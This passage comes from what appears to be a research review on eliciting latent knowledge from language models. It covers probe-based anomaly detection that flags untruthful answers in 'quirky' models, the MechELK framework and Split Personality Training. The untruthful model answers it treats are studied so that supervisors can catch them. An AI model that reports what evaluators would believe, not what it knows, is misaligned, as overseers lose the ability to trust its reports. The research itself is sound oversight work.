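The researchers also tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. A supervisor could use this method to flag suspect answers even when no probe reliably gives the right one. However, Bob's name appears in the prompt, which makes his cases more distinctive than a real deception might be.

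### Newer attempts to elicit a model's knowledge

*MechELK* (2026) describes a framework for finding the directions in a model's activations that represent its knowledge, and tests it partly on quirky models. One of its four measures is a consistency score, the average cosine similarity between the directions found for paraphrases of the same question. A direction that represented what people believe could score just as highly. Its measure of elicitation accuracy is more informative here because it compares answers with the truth, but it requires questions whose answers the researchers already know.

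*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, whereas many earlier methods attach a probe or train a separate decoder to interpret the model's activations. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, which may help it find information that an external decoder would miss. This access doesn't guarantee that the persona reports that information rather than what its trainers would believe. A useful test would give the persona the same facts each time, vary what the evaluator has seen, and check whether the persona's answers change.
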